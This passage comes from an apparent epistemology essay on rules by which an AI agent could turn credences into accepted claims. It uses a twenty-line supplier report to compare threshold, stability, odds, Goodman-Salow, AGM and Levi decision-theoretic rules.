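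### Using accepted claims as premises

Reasoning usually needs several premises at once. If the supplier agent accepts the account number, the address and the expiry date but is not allowed to use them together, it is hard to see what it gained by accepting them. This objection is most persuasive to philosophers who, like Ross and Schroeder, link belief itself to treating a claim as true in reasoning.

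A Lockean agent can still reason from several accepted claims if it uses them to find a possible conclusion and then checks whether that conclusion passes the threshold. If its lines are independent, the agent can accept that a form is correct when the form needs only the account number and the address, but not when it also needs the expiry date. This check requires a credence for the combination, which the agent often lacks. Without one, it can use Makinson's running total of possible error, which needs only the credences of the separate claims.

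Another option is to require a higher probability for each premise. In *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021) calculate how probable each claim in a series must be before a Lockean agent can believe the whole conjunction. They conclude that requiring high probability for belief does not always rule out believing long conjunctions. But 0.95 per line is too low for the supplier agent's twenty-line report.

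Dorst's own, more radical reply is that the attitude suited to premises is certainty, or credence 1, which Dorst equates with taking a claim for granted. Dorst agrees that this attitude is consistent, closed under conjunction and incompatible with leaving the opposite open. It is closed under conjunction because if A and B each have probability 1, so does "A and B". Belief is weaker; for example, a person who thinks that Steve will win the lottery would not use Steve's winnings as a premise in any plan.

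Taken strictly, this reply gives no premises at all to an agent that is 95% sure of each line. Dorst describes certainty as sensitive to context, following proposals by Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco without defending them in detail. On this view, an agent might take the account number for granted while it fills in a draft but not when it is about to pay. But the accuracy theorem contains no rule for moving from 0.95 to 1, and acceptance is closer to what Dorst calls taking for granted than to what Dorst calls belief. The theorem is therefore a good argument for using the threshold to decide which answers to give, line by line, but a much weaker one for passing the same lines to the next step as fixed premises.

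### When the evidence is only statistical

Some objections to the threshold rule concern single claims, so giving up conjunction closure does not answer them. Suppose that 95% of the suppliers in a registry hold a valid safety certificate, and one agent knows nothing else about whether a particular supplier does. Another agent has read that supplier's certificate and is also 95% sure that it is valid, allowing for forgery or misreading. Under the threshold rule, either both agents should accept that the supplier holds a valid certificate or neither should. Many philosophers think that only the agent that read the certificate has grounds for believing this.

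Silva calls this the problem of merely statistical evidence. Such evidence supports a claim only by making it likely. It doesn't entail the claim, make it the best explanation of anything, or come from a source such as perception or memory. Jackson (2020) groups such cases with lottery cases and hedged assertions, and looks for one explanation of why they seem to call for a higher credence but not for belief.

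Lockeans reply that people form beliefs on such evidence all the time. Dorst's examples include someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain and says "I think it will", and a professor who tells a student "I think you'll find it manageable", knowing only that 90% of students get good grades in the class. It would be odd to say "the dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is". It would be just as odd to say that Tim thinks the dog is outside but doesn't believe it, so "think" does not seem to name a weaker attitude than "believe". Dorst takes much of this from *Belief is weak*, in which Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue that a person can believe a claim with relatively little confidence in it, but that asserting it requires something close to complete confidence. On this account, it is normal to believe that a lottery ticket will lose.

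Hawthorne and his co-authors find that "believe" and "think" pass two tests for whether an expression names a weak attitude. *Strong belief is ordinary* responds that several other everyday English expressions for attributing belief fail both tests. If so, ordinary language also describes a strong kind of belief, and the results for "think" do not show that all belief is weak.

Neither side's evidence about English verbs settles what the supplier agent may rely on. The registry figure also has a practical weakness because it is the same for every supplier. If the agent uses it to vet 1,000 suppliers, it accepts all 1,000 certificates as valid, including the 50 or so that are not. An agent that reads the documents would catch at least some of those. A Lockean can agree with this and keep the rule. Until the agent reads the certificate, 0.95 is the right credence, and accepting the claim still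 has a positive expected payoff when L is nine times T. But the threshold alone gives the agent no reason to read the certificate, even though reading it once could give the agent a much better credence.

### Learning something already accepted

The objections so far concern what an agent believes at one moment. In *The Review Paradox* (2013), Hannes Leitgeb argues that giving up conjunction closure also causes trouble over time. He presents four versions of the argument as a sequel to the preface paradox, and includes it again in *The Stability of Belief* as "the review argument".

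Suppose an agent with an acceptance threshold of 0.9 has credence 0.9 in each of two independent claims, A and B. It accepts both, but it does not accept "A and B", which has a credence of only 0.81. If it then learns for certain that A is true, its credence in A rises to 1, its credence in B stays at 0.9, and its credence in "A and B" rises to 0.9. The agent now accepts the conjunction, even though all it has learned is something it already accepted.

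The problem does not depend on these particular numbers. Once an agent learns that A is true, "A and B" is as probable as B, so with a fixed threshold the agent must accept both claims or neither. An agent that had accepted A and B but not their conjunction must therefore either start accepting the conjunction or stop accepting B. This conflicts with the natural idea that learning something one already believes should not change one's beliefs.

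A loss of B can happen in a ten-ticket lottery with one winner, where the agent accepts that each ticket will lose. Learning that ticket 1 has lost confirms one of these beliefs but lowers the probability of each of the others from 0.9 to 8/9, or about 0.889. That is below the threshold, so the agent drops the other nine beliefs.

A Lockean can reply that the agent did learn something new. Accepting A at 0.9 left a one-in-ten chance that A was false, and the new evidence removed it. Learning a claim can make a difference unless the agent's credence in it was already 1. This reply fits Dorst's distinction between believing a claim and taking it for granted. It also explains why an agent would check lines it already accepts, which would be pointless if accepting a line settled it. If a report has twenty independent lines, each at 0.95, the agent can accept the whole report only after confirming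 eighteen of them. The two unconfirmed lines then have a joint probability of 0.95 squared, just above the 0.9 threshold.

The reply works only for an agent that still has its credences. Suppose an agent accepts two claims, each with probability 0.9, but not their conjunction. The claims might be independent, or they might be that ticket 1 and ticket 2 will each lose the ten-ticket lottery. When the agent learns that one claim is true, it should accept the conjunction if the claims are independent, but drop the other claim if they are about the lottery. Its list of accepted claims is the same in both cases, so an agent that has discarded its probabilities can't use the threshold rule to revise what it accepts.

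## Accepting only what stays probable: stability and related rules

Each of the supplier report's twenty lines has a credence of 0.95 both when they all come from a single document and when an auditor has announced that exactly one is wrong. An agent that considers only each line's credence has to treat the two cases alike. If it accepts every line and respects conjunction closure, then in the auditor case it accepts a report that it knows is wrong. If it accepts no line, then in the single-document case it fails to accept a report that is very probably right. Avoiding both mistakes requires a rule that uses the whole joint distribution.

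### Why the credence in each claim is not enough

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, compare the step from credences to beliefs with a committee's step from votes to a verdict. A possibility with a probability of 0.05 corresponds to 5% of the committee, who vote for every claim that is true in that possibility. A claim's credence is its share of the vote. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. His theorem has a counterpart for committees that vote on logically connected claims, and Dietrich and List derive their result directly from that counterpart.

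Except in limiting cases, no rule for deriving beliefs from credences meets all four of the following conditions. The rule must work for any coherent set of credences. The resulting beliefs must be consistent and complete, so that for each claim, the agent believes either it or its negation. Whether the agent believes a claim may depend only on its credence in that claim. And an agent that is certain about everything must believe the claims it is certain are true.

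Completeness is a demanding requirement, since the supplier agent may have no view on whether a certificate is valid. But the threshold rule fails even if we require only closure and consistency. The auditor's announcement is a counterexample to any threshold up to 0.95, and a lottery with enough tickets is a counterexample to any other threshold below 1. Dietrich and List, in *The Relation between Degrees of Belief and Binary Beliefs*, also drop the assumption that credences fix beliefs, so that two agents with the same credences may believe different things, but the impossibility remains. They trace it to locality, the condition that belief in a claim depends on the credence in that claim alone, and conclude that any workable relation between credence and belief must be "holistic".

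Another option is to keep the threshold but make an exception for claims like "this lottery ticket will lose." The agent might accept a highly probable claim unless it belongs to a set of equally probable claims that cannot all be true. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, argue that a broad class of such proposals would let the agent accept only claims with probability 1.

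The argument uses a finite number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the agent accepts a claim that is less than certain, and so false in at least one possibility. Swapping that possibility with any other changes neither the logical relations nor the probabilities. If the exception mentions only logic and probability, the agent must therefore also accept the corresponding claim that is false in the other possibility. Repeating the swap produces a set of accepted claims that together rule out every possibility, so their conjunction is a contradiction.

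*The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a published reply, argues that Douven and Williamson's broader result shows less than they claim. According to the reply, they have precisely described one class of unacceptable claims, those about lotteries with equal chances. This allows rules that accept nothing uncertain when all the possibilities are equally likely but accept more when some are much more likely than others.

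### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb starts from the strongest claim an agent accepts, which is the conjunction of everything it accepts. The agent accepts exactly what follows from this claim, so conjunction closure holds automatically. Leitgeb requires the strongest claim to be stable, which means that its probability must stay above one half when the agent learns any evidence consistent with the claim.

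Call the strongest claim X, and think of it as the set of possibilities that the agent keeps open. The most damaging evidence consistent with X eliminates every possibility in X except one, and none of those outside. If w is the one that survives, then

P(X given that evidence) = P(w) / (P(w) + P(not X))

This is above one half exactly when P(w) is greater than P(not X), so X is stable exactly when each possibility it keeps is more likely than all the possibilities it excludes combined. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the test for any required level t. Each P(w) must be greater than P(not X) multiplied by t/(1 − t). For a claim to stay above 0.9, for example, each possibility it keeps must be more than nine times as likely as everything it excludes.

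Leitgeb's main theorem connects stability to the threshold rule. Setting aside possibilities with probability zero, an agent can have coherent credences, consistent and logically closed beliefs, and a threshold that exactly separates what it believes from what it doesn't, if and only if its strongest belief is stable.

To prove this, first suppose X is stable, and set the threshold at P(X). Every claim that follows from X passes. A claim that is false in some possibility w in X has a probability of at most 1 − P(w), which is less than P(X) because w is more likely than everything outside X combined, so the claim fails. Now suppose X is not stable. Then some possibility w in X is no more likely than everything outside X combined. The claim "not w" therefore has a probability of at least P(X), so it passes any threshold that X passes, although it doesn't follow from X.

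One of Leitgeb's examples has eight possibilities, the last with probability zero. To find the stable sets, the agent goes down the list and compares each probability with the total for everything below it:

| Possibility | Probability | Total down to here | Total below | Stable if the agent stops here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.882 | 0.118 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.94 | 0.06 | No |
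| 4 | 0.03994 | 0.97994 | 0.02006 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.99794 | 0.00206 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.00006 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A bold agent accepts that possibility 1 is true. A more cautious agent accepts only "1 or 2", or "1, 2, 3 or 4". No agent may accept "1, 2 or 3" as its strongest claim, because possibility 3 is slightly less likely than the possibilities ranked below it combined. Each stable set contains all the smaller ones, so there is always a strongest stable claim. In his 2013 work, Leitgeb had the agent adopt that claim, and Mierzewski calls this the stability rule. Leitgeb's later theory, the Humean thesis, requires only that the agent's strongest belief be stable.

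The agent in this example also has little freedom in choosing its threshold. For "1 or 2" to be its strongest belief, the threshold must be above 0.658 (the probability of "not 2") and no higher than 0.882. For "1, 2, 3 or 4", it must be above 0.96006 and no higher than 0.97994. The supplier agent's threshold of 0.9 lies between these ranges. At that threshold, the agent would accept "1, 2 or 3" (probability 0.94) and "1, 2 or 4" (about 0.92), but not "1 or 2", which follows from the two together.

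Flaminio and colleagues describe the distributions for which some threshold below 1 gives a closed set of beliefs that goes beyond what is certain. If every possibility has nonzero probability, such a threshold exists exactly when the distribution has a "step". A step is a possibility that is more likely than all the less likely ones combined, provided there is at least one less likely possibility. Their example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, has steps at 0.6 and 0.3, which give closed belief sets at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.65, closure fails because the agent would accept that the first or third possibility is true, and that the first or fourth is true, but not that the first is true, which follows from the other two beliefs.

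They also prove that a strongest belief that leaves n possibilities open must have a probability above n/(n + 1). That threshold is one half for one possibility and 21/22, or about 0.955, for twenty-one. The supplier agent would leave twenty-one possibilities open if it accepted that at most one of its twenty lines is wrong, since all the lines could be right or any one of the twenty could be wrong. But that claim has a probability of only 0.74.

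### The twenty claims under stability

What the supplier agent may believe depends on the question it asks. A question divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive answers, called a partition, and the agent applies the stability test to those answers. From here on, the agent adopts the strongest stable claim.

Suppose the agent asks which of the twenty independent claims are true. The possible answers are the 1,048,576 combinations of true and false claims. Combinations with the same number of false claims are equally likely, so the agent must keep all of them or none. Each additional false claim makes a combination 19 times less likely (0.95 divided by 0.05), but there are at least twenty combinations for any number of false claims from one to nineteen. If the agent keeps combinations with up to k false claims, where k is below nineteen, those with k + 1 are together at least 20/19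 times as likely as any single combination with k, so the test fails. It succeeds only when the agent excludes just the combination in which all twenty claims are false, which is 19 times less likely than any combination with nineteen false claims. The strongest conclusion the agent may believe is therefore that at least one of the twenty claims is true.

Suppose instead that the agent asks how many claims are false. There are now twenty-one possible answers, and the most likely are one (0.377), none (0.358), two (0.189) and three (0.060). Neither "one" nor "none" is more likely than all the other answers combined, but each is more likely than two or more false claims (0.264 in total). The agent therefore believes that at most one claim is false, which has a probability of 0.74.

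If the agent asks about one claim alone, it has two answers, at 0.95 and 0.05, and it believes the claim.

Small changes in credence can greatly change what an agent believes. If each of the twenty claims had a credence of 0.97, the probability that all are true would be 0.54, and an agent that asked which claims are true would believe every one of them and their conjunction. At 0.96, that probability would be only 0.44, and the agent would believe only that at least two of the twenty are true. Adding a claim can have a similar effect. With thirteen independent claims at 0.95, the probability that all are true is 0.513, so the agent believes them all. Adding a fourteenth at the same credence lowers the probability to 0.488, and the agent stops believing any of the first thirteen, although it has learned nothing about them.

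A designer might object that a belief with a probability of 0.54 is a poor basis for an order, and set the stability level at 0.9 instead of one half. The agent would then believe all twenty claims only if their conjunction had a probability above 0.9, which takes a credence of about 0.995 in each. But its belief about how many claims are false would weaken from "at most one" to "at most seven". It couldn't believe "at most six", because six errors are only about 8.7 times as likely as more than six, and the rule requires a ratio of nine. Few people would find "at most seven" a useful summary of a report with one expected error.

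The designer can avoid this by following Leitgeb's later theory, which keeps the stability level at one half and picks a weaker stable claim. "At most two are false" is stable and has a probability of 0.92. On this question, an ordinary threshold of 0.9 already gives a closed set of beliefs whose strongest member is that claim.

### The odds rule

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed a different rule in 2012. Their agent doesn't compare a possibility with everything it excludes. It compares each possibility with the single likeliest one and rejects those that are much less likely. In Mierzewski's notation, the agent keeps a possibility w when

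P(w) / P(likeliest possibility) ≥ 1/q

where q is at least 1. The strongest accepted claim is that one of the remaining possibilities is true, so the accepted claims are again consistent and closed under conjunction. In a fair lottery, all the tickets are equally likely to win, so the agent rejects none of them and accepts nothing about which one will win.

With a cut-off of one tenth, the supplier agent accepts its whole report. The most likely combination is that all twenty claims are true, which has a probability of 0.36. Each combination with exactly one error is one nineteenth as likely, so the agent rejects it, along with every combination with more errors. It therefore accepts all twenty claims and their conjunction, although it thinks the conjunction is more likely false than true. It would do the same with a hundred independent claims at 0.95 each, whose conjunction has a probability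 of 0.006.

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, regard this as the rule's main defect. They imagine someone who holds a deck that is 90% likely to be an ordinary pack of 52 cards and 10% likely to be a trick pack of 52 aces of spades. The person asks which deck it is and which card they will draw. "Ordinary pack, and I draw the four of hearts" has a probability of about 0.017, as does every other ordinary-pack answer. "Trick pack" has a probability of 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.2, the person rejects all 52 ordinary-pack answers and accepts that the deck is a trick one, even though this is only 10% likely. If the ordinary pack had more kinds of card, the accepted claim could be arbitrarily improbable.

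The agent would get a sensible answer if it asked only whether the deck is ordinary. A supplier agent could ask how many of its claims are false. With the same cut-off of one tenth, it would accept "at most three", which has a probability of 0.98. But if a designer has to choose the question carefully to keep the agent from accepting improbable claims, they could simply add a minimum probability instead.

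### Revising beliefs and updating probabilities

Lin and Kelly designed the odds rule so that two ways of responding to new evidence lead to the same beliefs. An agent can update its probabilities and then work out what to accept, or it can directly revise what it already accepts. When both routes lead to the same beliefs, Lin and Kelly say that belief revision tracks updating. An agent whose revision method tracks updating could pass on its beliefs and a plan for revising them, and a later step would reach the same conclusions as it would with the probabilities.

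The best-known theory of how to revise beliefs directly is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. If the evidence is consistent with what an AGM agent believes, the agent keeps all its old beliefs and adds only the evidence and what logically follows from the two together. If the evidence contradicts its beliefs, the agent needs some ranking of the alternatives to decide what to believe instead.

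Stable sets provide such a ranking. In Leitgeb's eight-possibility example, the agent first believes possibility 1. If it learns that either 3 or 4 is true, it takes the smallest stable set that contains at least one of them, "1, 2, 3 or 4", and removes what the evidence excludes, leaving "3 or 4". If it updates its probabilities instead, possibility 3 rises to 0.59 and 4 to 0.41. The strongest stable claim is then that 3 is true, so the two methods lead to different beliefs.

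The disagreement can arise even when the evidence is something the agent already believes. The supplier agent that asks how many claims are false believes "at most one". Suppose an auditor confirms this with certainty. An AGM agent would change nothing. But the updated probabilities are 0.487 for no false claims and 0.513 for one, so an agent using the stability rule concludes that exactly one claim is false. Leitgeb's review argument therefore applies in part to the stability rule too, since an agent using it can gain a belief by learning something it already accepts, though it never loses one that way.

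Kelly and Lin proved that AGM revision cannot track updating under any acceptance rule that meets certain minimal conditions, so the conflict doesn't depend on the details of stability. As Mierzewski explains, the proof points to a tension between two AGM principles, rational monotonicity and reasoning by cases. Under rational monotonicity, learning something the agent hasn't ruled out should not make it drop any belief. Under reasoning by cases, an agent that would accept a claim whichever of two things it learned should already accept the claim if it knows that one or the other is true.

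The stability rule keeps monotonicity but gives up reasoning by cases. In Mierzewski's example, a ball is drawn from an urn containing four red balls, three green and three blue. If the agent learns that the ball is green, it accepts that the ball is not blue. If it learns that the ball is not green, the probability of red rises to 4/7, and it again accepts that the ball is not blue. Before learning either, it accepts nothing about the colour, because accepting "red or green" would rule out blue but not green, even though each has a probability of 0.3.

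Mierzewski leaves readers to decide how irrational this is, and suggests that planning for a hypothetical case may differ from actually learning something. The result looks worse when the probabilities are compared, because the agent doesn't accept "not blue" at 0.7 but does accept it at 0.57, after learning that the ball isn't green. An agent with access to tools could therefore get permission to rely on a claim by running a check that was bound to lead to acceptance, even if the result made the claim less likely.

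The odds rule instead gives up monotonicity. Suppose the supplier's office is in London with probability 0.80, Leeds with 0.15 or York with 0.05. With a cut-off of one tenth, the agent rejects York, which is only one sixteenth as likely as London. It then learns that the office isn't in London. This is consistent with its beliefs, since it hadn't ruled out Leeds. But York is now a third as likely as Leeds, so the agent drops its belief that the office isn't in York. This seems right, because it had rejected York only by comparison with London.

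The odds rule makes tracking simple because evidence that eliminates some possibilities leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. The agent can store a list of pairs in which one possibility is more than ten times as likely as the other. When evidence arrives, it crosses out the eliminated possibilities, then any possibility that is paired with a more likely one still remaining, and accepts that the truth is among the rest. If the supplier agent learns that line 7 is wrong, it crosses out every combination in which line 7 is right and accepts the other nineteen lines. It needs no probabilities to do this, but the probability that all nineteen lines are right is only 0.38.

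No ordering of this kind can reproduce the stability rule. Suppose the best answers in a ranking are "none" and "one". When the auditor confirms that at most one line is wrong, the agent removes all the other answers and these two are still the best, but under the stability rule the agent would drop "none". Mierzewski therefore represents revision as a function that takes each possible piece of evidence and returns the strongest claim the agent would then accept. The 2025 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a function to come from some probability distribution through the stability rule, first for a stability level of one half and then for any level that is a fraction.

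One condition is that what the agent accepts must imply the evidence. Another is that the agent must keep its beliefs if the evidence is consistent with them. A third applies when A, B and C are mutually exclusive: if the agent would accept A on learning "A or B", and B on learning "B or C", it must accept A on learning "A or C". But conditions like these don't guarantee that a distribution exists. Mierzewski adds a version of a cancellation axiom that Dana Scott introduced in 1964 for comparisons of probability. It rests on the fact that two lists of events must have the same total probability if every possibility occurs equally often in both. So the events in one list can't all be likelier than their counterparts in the other.

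This result is discouraging for an agent that wants to discard its probabilities. Mierzewski shows that with n possibilities, a revision plan depends on n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) comparisons, each between one possibility and a set of others. The question of how many of the supplier's claims are false has 21 possible answers, which gives about 22 million comparisons. Many of them follow from others, but storing 21 probabilities is far easier. Mierzewski also observes that the conditions implicitly encode some of the probabilistic structure they were supposed to replace.

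Leitgeb responds by relaxing the stability rule. After learning "3 or 4" in his example, the agent may stay with that claim, since it is stable, and need not go on to believe 3. AGM revision always gives a stable result. Mierzewski objects that the threshold may then have to change when the agent learns something. The threshold can be no higher than 0.54 if the agent is to believe possibility 1 at the start, but it must be above 0.59 if the agent is not to believe 3 afterwards. Mierzewski finds no clear reason to change it unless one already wants AGM for its own sake, as Leitgeb does.

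Flaminio and colleagues change the way the agent updates its probabilities. If it learns a claim that it already accepts, their agent changes nothing. If the claim was below the threshold, the agent raises its probability exactly to the threshold and rescales the other probabilities to fit. Among all distributions that put the claim at the threshold, this one departs least from the original, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also show when the new beliefs are closed. If the claim has probability P, its least likely possibility has probability τ and the threshold is λ, it is enough that

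P < τλ / (1 − λ)

Suppose the supplier agent has a threshold of 0.9 and an auditor reports that at most one line is wrong. P is 0.74, τ is 0.358 and the right-hand side is about 3.2, so the condition holds. The agent raises its probability that at most one line is wrong to 0.9, made up of 0.44 for no errors and 0.46 for exactly one, and its beliefs are closed.

This removes Leitgeb's review problem, but only because the agent doesn't learn from confirmation. If the auditor later proved that at most one line was wrong, the agent would leave the claim at 0.9. It would have no reason to verify anything it had already accepted, however much depended on it. The method also doesn't guarantee closure or consistency in general, and it can make the agent give up old beliefs after learning something compatible with them.

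### Should beliefs be stable at all?

Goodman and Salow reject the idea that rational belief should survive all compatible evidence. In their example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. An observer willing to accept claims that are at least 0.99 probable believes that this will happen within seven flips (probability 127/128). The first flip lands tails, which is compatible with that belief but lowers the chance of heads within the original seven flips to 63/64, or about 0.984. The observer should now believe only that heads will come by the eighth flip, and Goodman and Salow think this is exactly right.

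The stability rule gives the observer no such belief to begin with. The chance that the first heads comes on flip 7 is 1/128, and so is the chance that it comes later, so the belief that the flips will stop by the seventh fails the test because the two chances are equal. The same happens at every other number. Goodman and Salow also consider a stronger version of the theory, in which the condition must keep holding at the same threshold as the flips go on. The only informative belief it allows about the number of flips is that there will be just one. An agent waiting for an unreliable server to respond is in much the same position, and it would be odd if it could never accept that the server will respond within some number of attempts.

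Their own rule ranks the answers to a question by probability. The agent rules out an answer if the strictly likelier answers already have a total probability of at least the threshold, and it keeps the rest. The strongest accepted claim therefore always meets the threshold, which the odds rule does not guarantee, and the agent's beliefs are still closed. The drawback is that the agent can lose beliefs after learning evidence compatible with what it believes, as with the coin, and can gain new beliefs after learning something it already believed. But it never loses a belief by learning something it already believed.

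With a threshold of 0.9, the supplier agent that asks which of the twenty claims are true keeps the combination with no false claims, then the twenty with one, then the 190 with two. Together these have a probability of 0.92, so the agent accepts that at most two claims are false. It reaches the same conclusion if it asks only how many are false. When it asks about all twenty together, it doesn't accept any particular claim.

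### The choice of question

All three rules depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. The table gives the strongest claim that each allows the supplier agent to accept, with its probability:

| Question | Stability rule | Odds rule (cut-off 0.1) | Goodman and Salow's rule (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the twenty are true? | Not all are false (almost 1) | All are true (0.36) | At most two are false (0.92) |
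| How many are false? | At most one (0.74) | At most three (0.98) | At most two (0.92) |
| Is this one claim true? | Yes (0.95) | Yes (0.95) | Yes (0.95) |
| Are all twenty true? | No (0.64) | No view | No view |

An agent that follows the stability rule and asks about each line separately believes every line. If it then asks whether the whole report is correct, it believes the report is not. Its twenty-one answers are jointly inconsistent, like the beliefs of Makinson's writer.

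Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on the question and treats this as part of the theory. A reasoner always works in some context, which determines the distinctions that matter, and conjunction closure applies only within that context. This also gives him an answer to the lottery paradox. If someone asks which of a million tickets will win, every answer is equally likely, so they don't accept of any particular ticket that it will win or that it will lose. They may accept that ticket 1 will lose if they ask only about that ticket. The paradox arises when someone combines the answers to a million separate questions as if they all belonged to one.

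The reply is consistent, but it makes the choice of question very important, and the most detailed question is often useless. Goodman and Salow imagine a hundred flips of a fair coin. It seems reasonable to believe that there won't be more than 90 heads, and their rule and the odds rule both allow this belief if the question is how many heads there will be. But if the question is what the exact sequence will be, all the answers are equally likely, and those two rules and the stability rule allow belief only in what is certain. Goodman and Salow use the example against their own theory as well as its rivals, since only the detailed question would guarantee the more orderly response to new evidence that they prove for some cases.

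Staffel raises a different objection about lotteries. Purely statistical evidence can make a credence stably high, so stability doesn't explain why people hesitate to believe claims supported only by such evidence. In the lottery where Peterson holds 520 tickets and Steve 480, the stability rule requires an agent that asks who will win to believe that Peterson will, with a credence of 0.52. If an agent knows only that 95% of registered suppliers hold a valid certificate and asks whether a particular supplier does, the rule requires it to believe so. Leitgeb can reply that the agent would not hold this belief if it asked a more detailed question, such as which of the registered suppliers lacks a certificate. But the agent's evidence is the same whichever question it asks, so the reply doesn't show what is wrong with relying on that evidence. The threshold rule has the same problem.

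Another problem is that the threshold depends on the reasoner's credences. Leitgeb holds that the context fixes the threshold along with the question, and that the credences can help determine which thresholds are available. That may be acceptable for a person, but a company that wants to set its agent's threshold at 0.9 and audit it later can't use a theory that allows 0.88 and 0.97 on one question but not 0.9. The company could instead set 0.9 as a minimum and let the agent accept the strongest stable claim that reaches it. In Leitgeb's example, the agent would then accept "1, 2, 3 or 4", which has a probability of 0.98.

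Software also makes it hard to keep questions separate. A person who has just thought about each ticket may notice that they are now asking about the whole lottery. An agent that checks twenty supplier claims in twenty separate calls writes twenty answers into one file, and the program that reads the file has no record of the questions behind them. If the order depends on all twenty claims, the agent has to ask about them together before it places the order. Under the stability rule, it would then believe that the report contains an error. If the order depends only on the account number and the address, the agent should ask whether both are correct, and the answer is yes, with probability 0.90.

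## Letting the costs of error decide

An agent may be 95% sure of both the address for mailing a brochure and the account number for a large payment. Under the stability rule, the odds rule or a single fixed threshold, it would treat the two details alike, even though a wrong address wastes a stamp and a wrong account number can lose the whole payment. On decision-theoretic accounts of acceptance, an agent accepts a claim when accepting it leads to better consequences, on average, than not accepting it.

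### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis without considering the consequences of being wrong. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists required, if they set one, for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

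Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the consequences of error matter, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole lot is safe doesn't specify what the vaccine is for, and the evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If the laboratory accepts the hypothesis for every use, a physician may give children vaccine without enough evidence that it is safe, but if it applies the stricter standard to everyone, a vet has to discard vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed giving both of them the probability that the lot is safe and letting each decide, or else making a separate decision for each use.

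Rudner had already considered the first of these options, and argued that reporting that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting the further hypothesis that its probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting that hypothesis than any other, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against the view that scientists assign probabilities rather than accept hypotheses. He also admitted that this view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. The dispute continues, and Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

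Jeffrey's first option works fairly well for the supplier report. The agent can print 0.95 next to the address, and the marketing and finance departments can each decide whether that is good enough. But someone has to choose which reading of the model's confidence to print, and Kim and Kang found that this choice can make a large difference. The option fails altogether when the agent places the order itself, because no reader is left to decide. Jeffrey compares betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold with walking onto it. A person can bet any amount of money, but "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". An agent that acts on its own claims therefore needs the second option, a separate decision for each use.

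### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi also treats acceptance as a decision, but he weighs gains and losses in inquiry rather than in money or health. Levi (2005) points out in *Degrees of Belief* that an inquirer who cared only about avoiding error would never accept anything uncertain, since the safest answer to any question is the one that rules nothing out. People accept more because they also want information and will risk some error to get it.

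The inquirer begins with a question and a list of mutually exclusive answers. Each answer x has a credence P(x) and a second number, M(x), which measures how much information the inquirer would gain by ruling x out. The values of M add up to 1. Levi also gives the inquirer a degree of boldness b, from 0 to 1, which determines how much risk of error a given amount of information is worth. Ruling out x adds P(x) to the risk of error and brings a benefit of b × M(x), so the inquirer should rule out x exactly when

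P(x) < b × M(x)

The inquirer then accepts that one of the remaining answers is true, and everything that follows from this. The accepted claims are therefore closed under conjunction, but only for that question. Levi limits boldness to 1 so that a false answer, however informative, is never worth more than a true one.

*Potential Answers* (Olsson, 2006) illustrates the rule with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue in a chemical reaction. The credences are 0.9 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue, and each colour has an M of one third. At a boldness of 0.3, the inquirer rules out any colour with a credence below 0.1, and so accepts that the liquid will turn red. At a boldness of 0.2, the cut-off drops to about 0.067, and the inquirer accepts only that the liquid will turn red or white. The more cautious inquirer may then want to run the experiment.

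Suppose the supplier agent has a boldness of 0.3 and asks how many of its twenty independent claims are false. If the twenty-one possible answers are equally informative, the cut-off is 0.3/21, or about 0.014. The agent rules out four or more errors and accepts that at most three claims are false. Levi allows the agent to apply the rule again to the remaining answers, after rescaling their probabilities and informativeness weights. With four answers left, the cut-off is 0.075. The rescaled probability of three errors is 0.061, so the agent rules out that answer too. A third round rules out nothing more. The agent therefore accepts that at most two claims are false, which had a probability of 0.92 at the start. If it asks about one claim alone, it accepts the claim.

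Olsson doubts that a result like "red or white" answers the original question, since someone who asked for the colour would go on looking. The result answers a more modest question, about the strongest conclusion the evidence allows. "At most two claims are false" has the same limitation, because a payment program can't determine from it whether to use the account number.

The choice of M can also matter more than the evidence. Suppose the agent asks only whether all twenty claims are true. Its designer wants complete reports, so he or she treats ruling out "some are false" as four times as informative as ruling out "all are true", which gives M values of 0.8 and 0.2. At a boldness of 0.9, the agent rules out "some are false" because its probability, 0.64, is less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The agent therefore accepts that the whole report is correct, although the probability of that is only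 0.36.

### Kaplan and Maher

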